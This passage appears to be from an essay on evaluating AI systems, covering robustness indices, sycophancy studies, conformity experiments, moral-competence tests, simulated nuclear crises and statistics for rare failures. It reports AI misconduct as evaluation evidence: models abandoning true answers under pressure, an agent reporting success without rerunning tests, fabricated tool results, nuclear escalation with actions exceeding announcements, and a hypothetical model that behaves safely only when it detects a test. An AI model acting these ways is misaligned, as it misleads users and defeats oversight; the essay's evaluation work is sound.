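Profile stability compares the shape of a profile before and after a perturbation. The evaluator tests all ten domains in ordinary conditions, then repeats the tests after a delay, without a tool, or with reworded questions. For each perturbation j, r_j is the correlation between the old and new scores. It is 1 if the domains keep their relative positions exactly, 0 if the two profiles are unrelated, and −1 if strengths and weaknesses swap places. Then

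r̄ = tanh(average of arctanh(r_j))

profile stability = (1 + r̄) / 2

The function arctanh stretches out correlations near 1, which makes them more suitable for averaging, and tanh reverses the stretching.

To measure durable learning, the evaluator teaches the system new facts and procedures, tests it immediately, and tests it again in fresh sessions after one, three and seven days. The system has no tools or notes from the lesson.

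durable learning = average over items and delays of min(1, later score / initial score)

If a system scores 80% after the lesson and then 60%, 40% and 20%, it has kept 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 of its first score, so its durable learning is the average, 0.5. As a rough guide, Reynolds suggests that people might retain 85% after a day and 70% after a week.

The error-decay index covers self-correction. The system makes five attempts at a task, with feedback such as "incorrect, try again" between them. If e₁ to e₅ are the error rates,

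improvement = (e₁ − e₅) / e₁, or 0 if errors have increased

backsliding = total of all increases in error / total of all changes in error

error decay = improvement × (1 − backsliding)

Error rates of 80%, 50%, 60%, 30% and 20% give an improvement of 0.75. The changes total 80 points, of which 10 are an increase, so backsliding is 0.125 and error decay is about 0.66.

Reynolds combines the three indices in a geometric mean, so that a serious weakness lowers the combined index more than it would lower an ordinary average. In his example, a system scores 0.9 on profile stability, 0.2 on durable learning and 0.9 on error decay. The combined index is (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9)^(1/3), or about 0.54, while the ordinary average would be 0.67.

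These figures are illustrative, like all the results in Reynolds's paper. He did not test a system, and nobody appears to have published the indices for a real one. The nearest evidence on retention is GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage in *A Definition of AGI*. If its durable learning were also zero, its combined index could not exceed 0.01, even with perfect scores on the other two indices. (Reynolds replaces an exact zero with one millionth.)

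### Where the indices break

Suppose a system loses a tool and its score in every domain falls by half. The old and new profiles still correlate perfectly, so profile stability is 1. Reynolds recognises this problem and adds a separate measure:

level = average over perturbations of min(1, mean score under perturbation / mean ordinary score)

The level here is 0.5, but the combined index leaves it out, so a reader who sees only that index could miss the loss.

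Under Reynolds's formula, an unrelated profile has a correlation of 0 and therefore a profile stability of 0.5. A profile that scores 0.5 is already random, not halfway to random reorganisation as Reynolds describes it. A system with a completely scrambled profile and 0.9 on the other two indices would have a combined index of 0.74. Using r̄ itself, with negative values set to zero, would be better.

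The averaging can also let a harmless perturbation almost completely hide a damaging one, because arctanh grows without limit as a correlation approaches 1. For example, if a profile correlates with the original at 0.999 after a rewording and at 0 after the loss of a tool, r̄ is 0.96 and profile stability is 0.98.

The correlation is undefined for a perfectly even profile, because the domains don't differ. A nearly even profile can get a low stability score even when conditions don't change. Suppose a system's true scores vary between domains with a standard deviation of 1 point, and each test has a random error of 2 points. Two runs in identical conditions would correlate at about 0.2, for a profile stability of 0.6. A jagged system whose scores vary by 20 points would have a stability of 0.995. The index therefore penalises the balanced profile expected of a general system.

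The delays make sense for testing durable learning but much less for testing profile stability. A deployed language model's parameters usually stay the same between sessions, so the model should do as well on a new reasoning test next week as it does today.

Guessing can inflate durable learning scores. If a system scores 80% on four-option questions after the lesson and then forgets everything, it will still get about 25% by guessing, which the formula counts as retaining 0.31 of what it learned. Evaluators could fix this by testing the system before the lesson and subtracting that score from the later scores.

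Reynolds also illustrates error decay with an impossible example, a hypothetical system with an improvement of 0.8 and backsliding of 0.6. If errors fall overall, the decreases must outweigh the increases, so backsliding has to be below 0.5.

### When a tool fails

Reynolds also proposes a test of whether a tool extends an ability or replaces a missing one. The evaluator runs the system with all its tools, with damaged tools (such as a database with 30% of its entries corrupt or missing), and with none. In his example, two systems retrieve facts with 80% accuracy when everything works. One falls to 45% with a damaged database and 20% with none, while the other falls to 70% and 65%. He treats a tool as an extension if the score drops by less than 20 points at each step and the profile keeps its shape. He treats it as a substitute if damage lowers the score by more than 30 points or removal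 causes a near-total collapse.

Under this test, a very short-sighted surveyor's glasses count as a substitute, although her work is perfectly good while she wears them. The test measures dependence on a tool, which matters more the more often the tool fails. Reynolds's two systems will average 79.4% and 79.9% if their tools are unavailable 1% of the time, but 60% and 75% if the tools are unavailable a third of the time.

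Different faults also call for different responses. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) simulates unreliable tools by rejecting 10% or 30% of an agent's calls at random. This mainly tests whether the agent tries again, since even at 30% only 2.7% of calls would fail three times in a row. *Bench2Robust* (2026) distinguishes between failures that retrying can fix, failures that require switching tools, and failures that nothing will fix. It found a broad gap in robustness across models and types of failure.

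A 50% success rate under faults could mean that an agent can do every task but recovers from only half the faults, or that it recovers from every fault but can do only half the tasks. *UndoBench* (2026) aims to measure these two abilities separately, using 36 ordinary workflows and 36 fault scenarios.

Recovery also depends on what information the agent receives. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites an experiment on the ToolMaze benchmark in which a monitor added a note to the failed result that named the fault and the tools available for recovery. Average success across four models rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. Missing information therefore explained part of the original weakness, but the models still failed most of the time. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents sometimes make up a result even when they have the error message, which is a failure of conduct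 as well as ability.

### Users who dispute correct answers

Reynolds's error-decay index can reward a system for reversing its answer whenever anyone objects. On yes-or-no questions, such a system will correct all its mistakes, because the evaluator objects only to wrong answers. Real users also object to right answers, which the system would then change to wrong ones.

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play a confident but mistaken user. Each of 100 conversations began with a question that assumed a falsehood, such as that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. The simulated user then argued for up to 25 turns, adapting to each reply and choosing from 24 tactics. A judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, recorded a collapse if the tested model stated the falsehood as a general truth without qualification.

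| Model | No correct answer at the start | Collapse by turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 93% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 45% | 65% |

The collapse rates include the few conversations where the model never gave the correct answer. Models still collapsed late in the conversations. GPT-5.6 Terra held out for 20 turns in 42 conversations, then collapsed in seven of those over the next five turns. The four models collapsed less often when the user defended a stereotype, at rates of 20% to 62% by turn 25.

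The type of pressure made a large difference. DeepSeek's collapse rate at turn 5 was 20% with fixed scripts and 50% with an adaptive user. Models weakened their position after 44% of emotional appeals, compared with 20% of fallacious arguments that appealed to logic. The comparison between tactics is only suggestive, because the simulated user chose when to use each one.

The judge agreed with a human annotator on 88 of 100 replies. A conversation ends at the first reply the judge labels a collapse, so small judging errors can accumulate. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of replies, it would end 22% of 25-turn conversations by mistake. Such errors could explain some of the lowest rates for stereotypes, but not the rates in the table.

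In many collapses, the model still had the correct knowledge. Where written reasoning was available, it still contained the correct fact at the moment of collapse in 83% of cases for Gemini and DeepSeek and 50% for Claude. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) found the same pattern in conversations with eight turns of pressure. A profile based on final answers would record a loss of knowledge even where the model had changed only the answer it gave.

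A model may also change its answer just because someone asks again. To control for this, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, compared each disputed answer with an otherwise identical replay without the user's objection. They ran about 760,000 replays with eleven models. On arithmetic problems, two Anthropic models reacted in opposite ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 visibly recalculated in 15% of replies without an objection and in 70% to 91% under most of the polite objections. When the user stated a contrary opinion, it gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. A count of changed answers alone would not show this difference.

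The wording of the user's objection also affects which models appear to resist pressure. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini's answers moved by 38 points when the user stated a contrary opinion, but by only 5 when the user expressed mild doubt. Ten models' rankings under the two types of objection were almost unrelated, so a single score for resistance to pressure would depend heavily on the wording the evaluator chose.

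Shorter exchanges do less damage than SPINE's long arguments, but the damage is still measurable. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which asking "are you sure?" changed an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks. Not every change makes an answer worse, but in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), false pressure lowered the accuracy of six models by an average of 6.3 points. A model that changed its answer was about three times as likely to abandon a right answer as to reach one. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges with no content made models abandon correct answers to short factual questions but didn't lead them to correct wrong ones, perhaps because such questions leave a model nothing to recalculate.

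Making models less likely to change their answers would not solve the problem, because they also keep answers they should drop. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), models answered questions about videos while receiving clues one at a time. When a new clue ruled out their previous answer, four leading models still repeated it 15% to 29% of the time. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that models gave opposing advice too much weight but also tended to keep an earlier answer when they could see it.

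Evaluators should measure two rates, as *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) does. Resistance is how often a model keeps a right answer when its peers are wrong, and receptivity is how often it accepts their right answer when its own is wrong. The study found that methods that improve one rate tend to reduce the other.

### How people respond to a group

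The best-known human experiment on such pressure is Solomon Asch's from the 1950s. Franzen and Mader repeated it in Bern and analysed the results of 202 people in *The power of social influence* (2023). Each participant said which of three lines matched a fourth in length, after hearing actors answer. When the actors all gave the same wrong answer, participants were wrong 33% of the time. Paying one Swiss franc for each right answer reduced this to 25%. Almost nobody made a mistake when the actors were right.

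This 33% can't be compared directly with SPINE's 65% to 97% to show that people are firmer than models. Franzen and Mader counted wrong answers, while Tang and colleagues counted conversations in which a model gave way at least once. In Asch's own results, according to *Manufacturing Pessimism*, participants conformed in about 32% of their answers under pressure, but about 75% of them conformed at least once. The pressure also differed, since Asch's actors never argued. A fair comparison would put people through the same 25-turn dispute as the models.

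Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, adapted Asch's design for six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The models chose words to fill blanks in sentences, first alone and then after reading the unanimous choice of up to ten invented participants. When the group chose a word that the model sometimes used alone, the model became more likely to choose it, by 22 points with one participant and 49 with ten. When the word's meaning was very different from that of the model's usual choice, the shift was about zero.

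The models therefore conformed when several answers were reasonable and resisted when the group's answer was far-fetched. That seems sensible, and better than how people did when matching lines. But because a sentence can have several good completions and only one line matches, this experiment measures changes in preference more than losses of accuracy.

The models may be responding to the repetition of a wrong answer rather than to a group. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), a wrong answer that appeared again in the text with no speaker changed the model's answer 91.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% when the same answer came from one named speaker.

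### Deadlines

Urgent wording alone seems to do little harm on easy questions. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025), nearly all models wrote less when the prompt was urgent, and their accuracy on two easy question sets hardly changed. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) interrupted models partway through their reasoning, either to force an immediate answer or to tell them to hurry. Hurried models did about as well as usual on easy problems, but in the worst case accuracy dropped by 30%.

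A good answer can also come too late when there is a real deadline. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), the limit was 2.1 seconds. Of 1,200 answers, the 148 with more than 400 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one) had the largest gains in value, but none of them arrived in time, while 97% of the answers without any reasoning did. An evaluator who ignored the deadline would give the model credit for reasoning that a user with this deadline could not use.

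### Distracting material

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added useless material to 2,766 problems and tested seven models from 2025 on them. The problems came from eleven datasets covering document search, reasoning, alignment and tool use. The added material was a random document, an unrelated chat history, or a passage written to resemble the problem without helping to solve it.

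Lee and colleagues averaged scores using a harmonic mean, which gives low scores extra weight. By this measure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 77.8 on the original problems and 48.0 with the look-alike passages. Its ordinary average fell less, from 80.2 to 57.0.

These results allow a rough trial of Reynolds's formulas on a real system, with Gemini's scores on the eleven datasets serving as its profile.

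| Added material | Correlation with original profile | Profile stability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random document | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Unrelated chat history | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Look-alike passage | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| All three combined | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Reynolds regards a profile stability of 0.85 or more as robust, so Gemini, at 0.90, qualifies. Yet with look-alike passages, its score on questions that require facts from several documents fell from 84 to 33, while its score on competition mathematics fell only from 87.7 to 83.2. A law firm that searches large collections of similar documents would need the separate scores, because it couldn't see the large drop on multi-document questions from the combined figure.

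Lee and colleagues also found that tools improved performance on the original problems but reduced it on versions with distracting material, apparently because agents relied on whatever the tools returned. Longer reasoning also made performance worse. Newer models may do better. The study had no human sample, so it does not show whether people would avoid the same mistakes.

### Very long tasks

Small risks of error add up over the steps of a long task, as they do over repeated tries, so an agent can fail even if its abilities haven't declined. To detect a decline, evaluators have to measure accuracy at each step.

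*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models a very simple task, looking up numbers and keeping a running total. According to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), accuracy per step fell as the task went on, and models made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones. Larger models had the same problem, but letting models reason before answering removed the effect of earlier mistakes.

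Models fail other long tasks because longer tasks are more likely to include a difficult step. *LEAD* (2026) found that errors in long puzzles were concentrated on a few hard steps. Someone testing a model on a 200-step task should identify the hard steps before concluding that the model cannot sustain long work.

Recent models still do poorly on some long chains of events. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event sets off the next. GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-step chains was about a fifth of its score on short ones. Its score fell much less in Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming harness, so the harness affects how much performance drops on longer chains as well as the score on short ones.

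### Agentic cognitive depth

Reynolds adds stability to an existing profile. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, October 2026) instead builds perturbations into the scores. Its profile scores the agent's whole run through a task from 0 to 1 on each of five criteria.

| Criterion | What the evaluator changes | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Context sensitivity | Relevant and irrelevant details of the task | Changing behaviour only when the details matter |
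| Temporal continuity | Contradictory facts, longer gaps before a fact is needed | Remembering facts and noticing contradictions |
| Multimodal coordination | The available tools and types of input | Doing better with all of them than with the best one alone |
| Adaptive interaction | Errors in the results from tools | Changing approach after a failure |
| Metacognitive monitoring | Difficulty, including unsolvable tasks | Accurate confidence, and effort that matches difficulty |

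In one example, a coding agent corrects a faulty comparison in a program, sees a different error, and undoes its correction while trying to fix the new error. It then reports success without rerunning the test. An ordinary benchmark would record only that the task failed. The profile would also show the agent's poor memory of its own edits, its failure to adapt to the new error, and the missing final check.

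Upreti and colleagues don't combine the five scores, partly because a low score is sometimes harmless. For example, a program that only summarises documents needs little memory between steps. This is better than Reynolds's single index, although some of the criteria need more work. The multimodal coordination score depends on the choice of tasks, because an agent gains nothing from a second tool if the first is sufficient. The adaptive interaction criterion rewards changing approach after a failure, but when a tool has only timed out, trying again may be the right response.

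The profiles in the paper are illustrative, and the paper leaves the benchmark itself to future work. It predicts that agents with the same overall success rate will have different profiles, and that these differences will predict how the agents fail in use. To keep costs down, it suggests running each task once for every perturbation, with repeated runs where possible. Repeated runs are essential because an agent that succeeds 80% of the time in all conditions would pass the original task and fail the altered one in 16% of pairs by chance. With single runs, an evaluator could easily mistake this for the effect of the perturbation.

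## Acting well when the situation is new and the stakes are high

An agent can keep all its abilities under pressure and still use them badly. The agent on the hospital's servers might delete the unowned archive within the hour, recovering smoothly from a disk error halfway through, and so destroy thousands of irreplaceable scans. Few benchmarks would count this as a failure. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, observe that benchmarks typically reward success on well-specified tasks, while human intelligence often shows most clearly when goals conflict, information is incomplete and the rules are ambiguous.

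### The parts of acting well

Acting well is too broad to test as a whole, but evaluators can divide it into five parts. The table lists the abilities from DeepMind's taxonomy that each part needs, mostly from metacognition, executive functions and social cognition. It also lists the tendencies that a profile of those abilities would miss.

| Part of acting well | Abilities a profile could score | Tendency it would miss |
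|---|---|---|
| Noticing that a situation is unfamiliar | Attention to unexpected changes, knowledge of one's own limits | Checking for differences before using a familiar method |
| Judging one's own uncertainty | Confidence calibration, noticing errors | Admitting doubts and acting on them |
| Weighing irreversible harm | Planning, working out what other people want | Avoiding risks to other people |
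| Choosing aims worth pursuing | Setting goals, resolving conflicts between them | Preferring worthwhile aims to harmful ones |
| Knowing when to stop or ask | Inhibitory control, knowledge of social norms | Stopping when no one has said to |

In a test of inhibitory control, the evaluator tells the system to hold back. Whether the agent would hold back in the hospital, where nobody tells it to, depends on its propensities, which DeepMind leaves out of its profiles. Burnell and colleagues blur the line between ability and propensity in one place, where they define social skills as including the ability to act according to social norms. But a system could follow those norms throughout a test and still ignore them once deployed.

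A low score on these abilities is more informative than a high one, because a system that cannot estimate its own uncertainty cannot take it into account, while a system that can estimate it may still ignore it.

A good ability score can hide a dangerous error when the harm is permanent. Suppose that losing the only copy of an archive would be 200 times as bad as the delay from calling a technician. An agent should then delete an archive only if it is more than 99.5% sure that another copy exists. Two agents each handle many archives, 98% of which have copies. One agent states a confidence of 98% and calls the technician every time. The other states 99.9% and deletes every archive, including the 2% that have no copy. On the predictability measure described earlier, which is one minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, the first scores 0.9804 and the second 0.9800. To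 see how much the agents differ, an evaluator would have to score their decisions, weighted by the consequences.

### Tests of moral competence

In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, proposed a way to evaluate moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), they distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which requires basing those outputs on the considerations that matter morally. The difference is important in new situations, where a system that has only learned the accepted answers to familiar dilemmas may have nothing to rely on.

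Haas and colleagues want evaluators to write new problems, because models have already been trained on the published ones and the experts' commentary on them. Evaluators should also vary the details of each problem to check that a system's answer changes only when it should. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, so a competent system would change its answer when the party is added, but not when the lie moves from Monday to Tuesday.

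Models' moral judgements have also changed in response to details with no moral content. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could affect a model's judgements. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld.

Haas and colleagues also point out that moral norms vary between cultures and suggest that a global initiative may have to develop separate evaluations. This variation would complicate a human-referenced score, since the same answer could rank at the 80th percentile in one country and the 30th in another.

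*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with people on two sets of 12 moral scenarios. The first set came from published research. The second was new and scattered the morally relevant facts among irrelevant details. Models and people had to identify the relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion, and say what other information would help. In each experiment, almost 600 assessors then chose the better of two responses without judging them against a fixed answer.

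On the published scenarios, four of the six models identified the relevant features better than people did, and no model was worse than people at any of the five tasks. On the new scenarios, three models were worse than people at identifying the features. The fitted results imply that assessors would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list of features to a person's list 53% of the time on the published scenarios, but only 41% of the time on the new ones.

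The irrelevant details may not explain the whole drop, because the two sets of scenarios differed in other ways and the models may have seen the published set in training. The human reference was also demanding, because it was the best of several human responses to each scenario. But the results suggest that being good at one part of acting well doesn't guarantee being good at another. Gemini 1.5 Flash was worse than people at identifying what mattered in the new scenarios, but better at saying what further information it needed.

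Professional philosophers did no better than other people on the new scenarios. Perhaps their training doesn't help with everyday dilemmas, or perhaps the assessors, who were members of the public, could not recognise better reasoning. A test scored by popular preference cannot distinguish these explanations.

Newer models seem to cope better with irrelevant material. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,000 scenarios, first alone and then with added details, emotional stories or unrelated chat histories. They measured how similar in meaning each model's list of relevant features was to the list it had given for the scenario alone. Average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 across the models, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated scenarios.

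This method needs no human baseline, which the researchers consider an advantage because people increasingly use AI to answer online surveys. They cite a study in which AI helped write up to 45% of the submissions. An average similarity can hide a serious omission. Suppose a model lists ten features, and nine of them have a match scoring 0.88 in its second list. The tenth, that a child is in danger, is missing from the second list, and its closest match there scores 0.60, but the average is still 0.85. The researchers also acknowledge that a model giving the same generic answer every time would appear perfectly stable, and that analysing a written case well does not show competence in practice.

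### Wise reasoning

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) focuses more on how a system manages its own thinking. It defines wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that analysis alone cannot solve, such as when the values at stake have no common scale, nobody can list the possible outcomes, or the situation is far outside anyone's experience.

Some of these strategies, many of them rules of thumb, deal with the problem itself. Others are metacognitive and manage those strategies. In one of the paper's examples, a world-class cardiologist consults a junior colleague who knows more about a patient's history. "Trust your own judgement" and "trust people who know more" are both sensible rules, but they conflict here, so she needs a way to choose. Johnson and colleagues describe three functions of metacognition: getting the information a strategy needs,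 choosing between conflicting strategies, and checking whether the result makes sense. The hospital agent would need all three to find out who owns the archive, decide whether speed or caution should come first, and notice that its plan would delete medical records.

To measure wisdom in AI, evaluators would start from tests in which people reflect on a social dilemma and raters score their reflections. They would write new, detailed versions for AI systems, including choices an agent might face itself, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. They would score the reasoning as well as the outcome, because a reckless decision sometimes turns out well.

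A system could still write a thoughtful reflection and then act recklessly. An evaluator could check for this by letting the system act after it reflects and recording whether the doubts it expressed changed its actions. Johnson and colleagues agree that benchmarks cannot replace real-world experience, and recommend introducing these systems slowly.

They also suggest a bias toward inaction, in which a system avoids actions that risk harm under any of several conflicting norms. This would protect the archive, but doing nothing can also cause harm if the servers are about to stop accepting new patient records. A test of when to stop should therefore include cases where stopping is the mistake, so that an agent that never acts can't get a perfect score.

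Johnson and colleagues hope that wise machines would also care about the common good, because people with wise metacognition tend to. This pattern may not hold among machines, just as the correlations behind *g* may not. A system trained to reflect carefully might become better at pursuing a bad goal.

### Whether a general intelligence must question its goals

In *AGI is missing two kinds of intelligence*, Geudens (2026) argues that the definition of AGI should include the choice of aims. He proposes two requirements. Epistemic generality is a system's ability to re-examine and correct its picture of the world, including its starting assumptions. Normative generality is its ability to re-examine its goals and recognise when one is incoherent, destructive, based on a falsehood or unworthy of pursuit. Without these abilities, he argues, greater intelligence may only make a system more efficient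 at doing the wrong thing.

Many people would reply that values are not intelligence. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a powerful AI whose goal is to make paperclips turns the whole Earth into paperclips and kills everyone in its way. The machine is dangerous because it is good at planning. Saying that it lacks general intelligence because its goal is bad would describe the danger less clearly, and might encourage people to assume that any true AGI must be safe.

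Geudens has a good answer for some goals, because ordinary reasoning can show what is wrong with them. The hospital wants free space so that it can keep patient records. An agent that deletes patient records to make space follows the instruction but defeats its purpose, and it could work this out by reasoning alone. It is reasonable to expect a general intelligence to find such contradictions. But a goal can also be coherent, well informed and cruel. Recognising that it is cruel may take intelligence, but rejecting it for that reason depends on values, so here the objection succeeds. A strict version of Geudens's requirement would also exclude the many people who rarely reconsider their deepest values.

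The definition matters less to someone deciding whether to use a system, because they need to know about its values either way. They would also want to know what the system does after it finds fault with a goal. It might tell its user, refuse to continue, or quietly pursue a different goal. Geudens suggests testing whether a system can tell its creators that their goals are foolish, which requires only the first of these.

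An evaluator could run that test with pairs of similar tasks, one with a flawed goal and one with a sound goal. A system that objects to 80% of the flawed goals and 5% of the sound ones would be much more useful than one that objects to 90% and 70%.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested conduct more directly by having models act as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against itself. Every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally a random accident replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell it was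 an accident.

Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself. The table shows how many times it reached or exceeded each level of escalation.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts or posturing | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Full strategic nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2 |

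The 95% in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to the mildest of these levels, which does not involve using a weapon. Both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars resulted from accidents that worsened an already extreme choice. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately. Still, every model used tactical nuclear weapons in most of the simulated crises it took part in.

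GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight of its appearances with a deadline, but in only one of six without. If the appearances were independent, chance would produce a pattern this strong about three times in 1,000. The deadline games also had different storylines, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. But testing GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have made it seem much more restrained than it was.

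In about 650 decisions, the models never chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. The most accommodating choice they made was to return to their starting positions. This is a serious limitation in a crisis. The Cuban missile crisis, for example, ended partly because President Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

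The games also provide evidence about metacognition. In one, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened strategic nuclear strikes in the same turn. In another, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffs might conceal a real attack, but still predicted only a threat, just before a full nuclear strike. In both cases, the model described its own possible error without correcting it. Raters looking for humility would probably have given both reflections some credit.

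It is harder to infer from the games how models would behave in a real crisis. The models were playing leaders, one of whom was described in the instructions as unpredictable. Payne quotes a remark about the advantages of seeming unpredictable as an example of Gemini's style, but according to his footnote, it comes from a game in which Claude played both sides. Some of what looks like personality may therefore come from the assigned role.

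The game also rewarded aggression. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, mostly because it held back, while Claude won two-thirds of its games against other models. Ranking the models by wins would put Claude first, although it threatened strategic strikes more often than the others.

The study had no human players. Payne cites earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. This is some evidence that people would have been more restrained, but the earlier work used different models and a different scenario.

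Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that nobody is giving a chatbot control of nuclear missiles, but that models already advise human strategists. A model that never suggests a concession could do harm even without controlling any weapons, because a leader under time pressure may consider only the options it lists.

### Honesty when the stakes rise

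Payne's games also show whether models did what they announced. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At middle levels, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced, and at high levels 60% were. This shows that honesty at low stakes can be a poor guide to honesty at high stakes, even within one game. It does not show that Claude would mislead its user, because misleading an enemy is allowed in a war game.

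To test honesty towards users, an evaluator needs a situation where someone relies on the system's report and the truth is unwelcome. The long arguments with a mistaken user, described earlier, nearly meet these conditions. Some models stated a falsehood while their written reasoning still contained the correct fact, which was arguably a failure of honesty as well as accuracy. An evaluator could also give an agent an impossible task, offer a reward for finishing it, and compare the agent's report with a log of what it did. OpenAI's 2026 disclosures of misbehaviour by its own agents show that failures of conduct also happen outside such experiments.

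### Simulated stakes and rare failures

A model may behave differently in a simulated war if it detects that nothing real is at stake. It might take more risks in what looks like a game, or be more careful in what looks like a safety test. Suppose a model detects nine tests in ten and causes no serious harm in those, but otherwise causes serious harm once in 1,000 tries. Evaluators would observe one failure in 10,000 tries, so the model would seem ten times safer than it is, however many of the same tests they ran.

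Even with perfectly realistic tests, rare failures take many trials to rule out. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, an evaluator needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

To conclude with 95% confidence that an agent's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the total needed rises to about 47,000. The effort may be worthwhile, because an agent that makes a million such decisions a year would fail about 100 times at that rate.

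The trials also have to come from the conditions that matter. If only 1% of the 30,000 trials are emergencies, the evaluator has seen 300 emergencies and can conclude only that the failure rate in an emergency is probably below 1%. Similar trials also provide less evidence. Payne's 21 games included 650 decisions and no concessions. Because decisions within a game depend on one another, it is safer to count whole games, and the data are consistent with a concession in as many as 13% of them. Treating the decisions as independent would suggest that these models concede less than 0.5% of the time.

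A human baseline for rare failures would need similar numbers. A sample of 500 people is large enough to place a system on a scale of memory. But if each person made the hospital decision once, the sample would probably not include a mistake that people make once in 10,000 tries.

### Human drivers as a reference

Driving is one area that has a human reference for rare failures. The AGI Society lists Waymo's comparisons of its driverless cars' crash rates with human benchmarks among the longer-standing evaluations of AI outside text. A crash does the same harm whoever is driving, and people drive so far each year that their crash rates are well known. The stakes are also real, and the cars face ordinary traffic rather than scenarios designed by an evaluator.

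For example, suppose people have two crashes with injuries per million miles on a city's roads, and driverless cars have 30 such crashes in 50 million miles. People would have had about 100 over the same distance. Chance alone would rarely change that number by more than 20, so the cars are clearly safer in this respect.

The same 50 million miles would provide very little evidence about deaths. If people have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, cars with the same rate would have a 61% chance of driving 50 million miles without one. It would take about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to conclude with 95% confidence that the cars' rate was lower.

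For the comparison to be fair, the human figures should also come from similar roads, weather and times of day. Crashes should be counted the same way for both, which is difficult because people often do not report minor ones. An evaluator should record how often the cars refuse a trip or stop and block the road, because a car can avoid crashes by avoiding difficult conditions, just as the hospital agent can avoid mistakes by never deleting anything.

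A low crash rate reflects the situations the cars have met, most of which were routine. It is weak evidence of how they would handle an emergency that has never come up, and it does not carry over to other kinds of work. Few other professions have a record of human failures comparable to the one for driving. A hospital that wanted such a record could begin by counting how often its technicians delete something that turns out to be the only copy.
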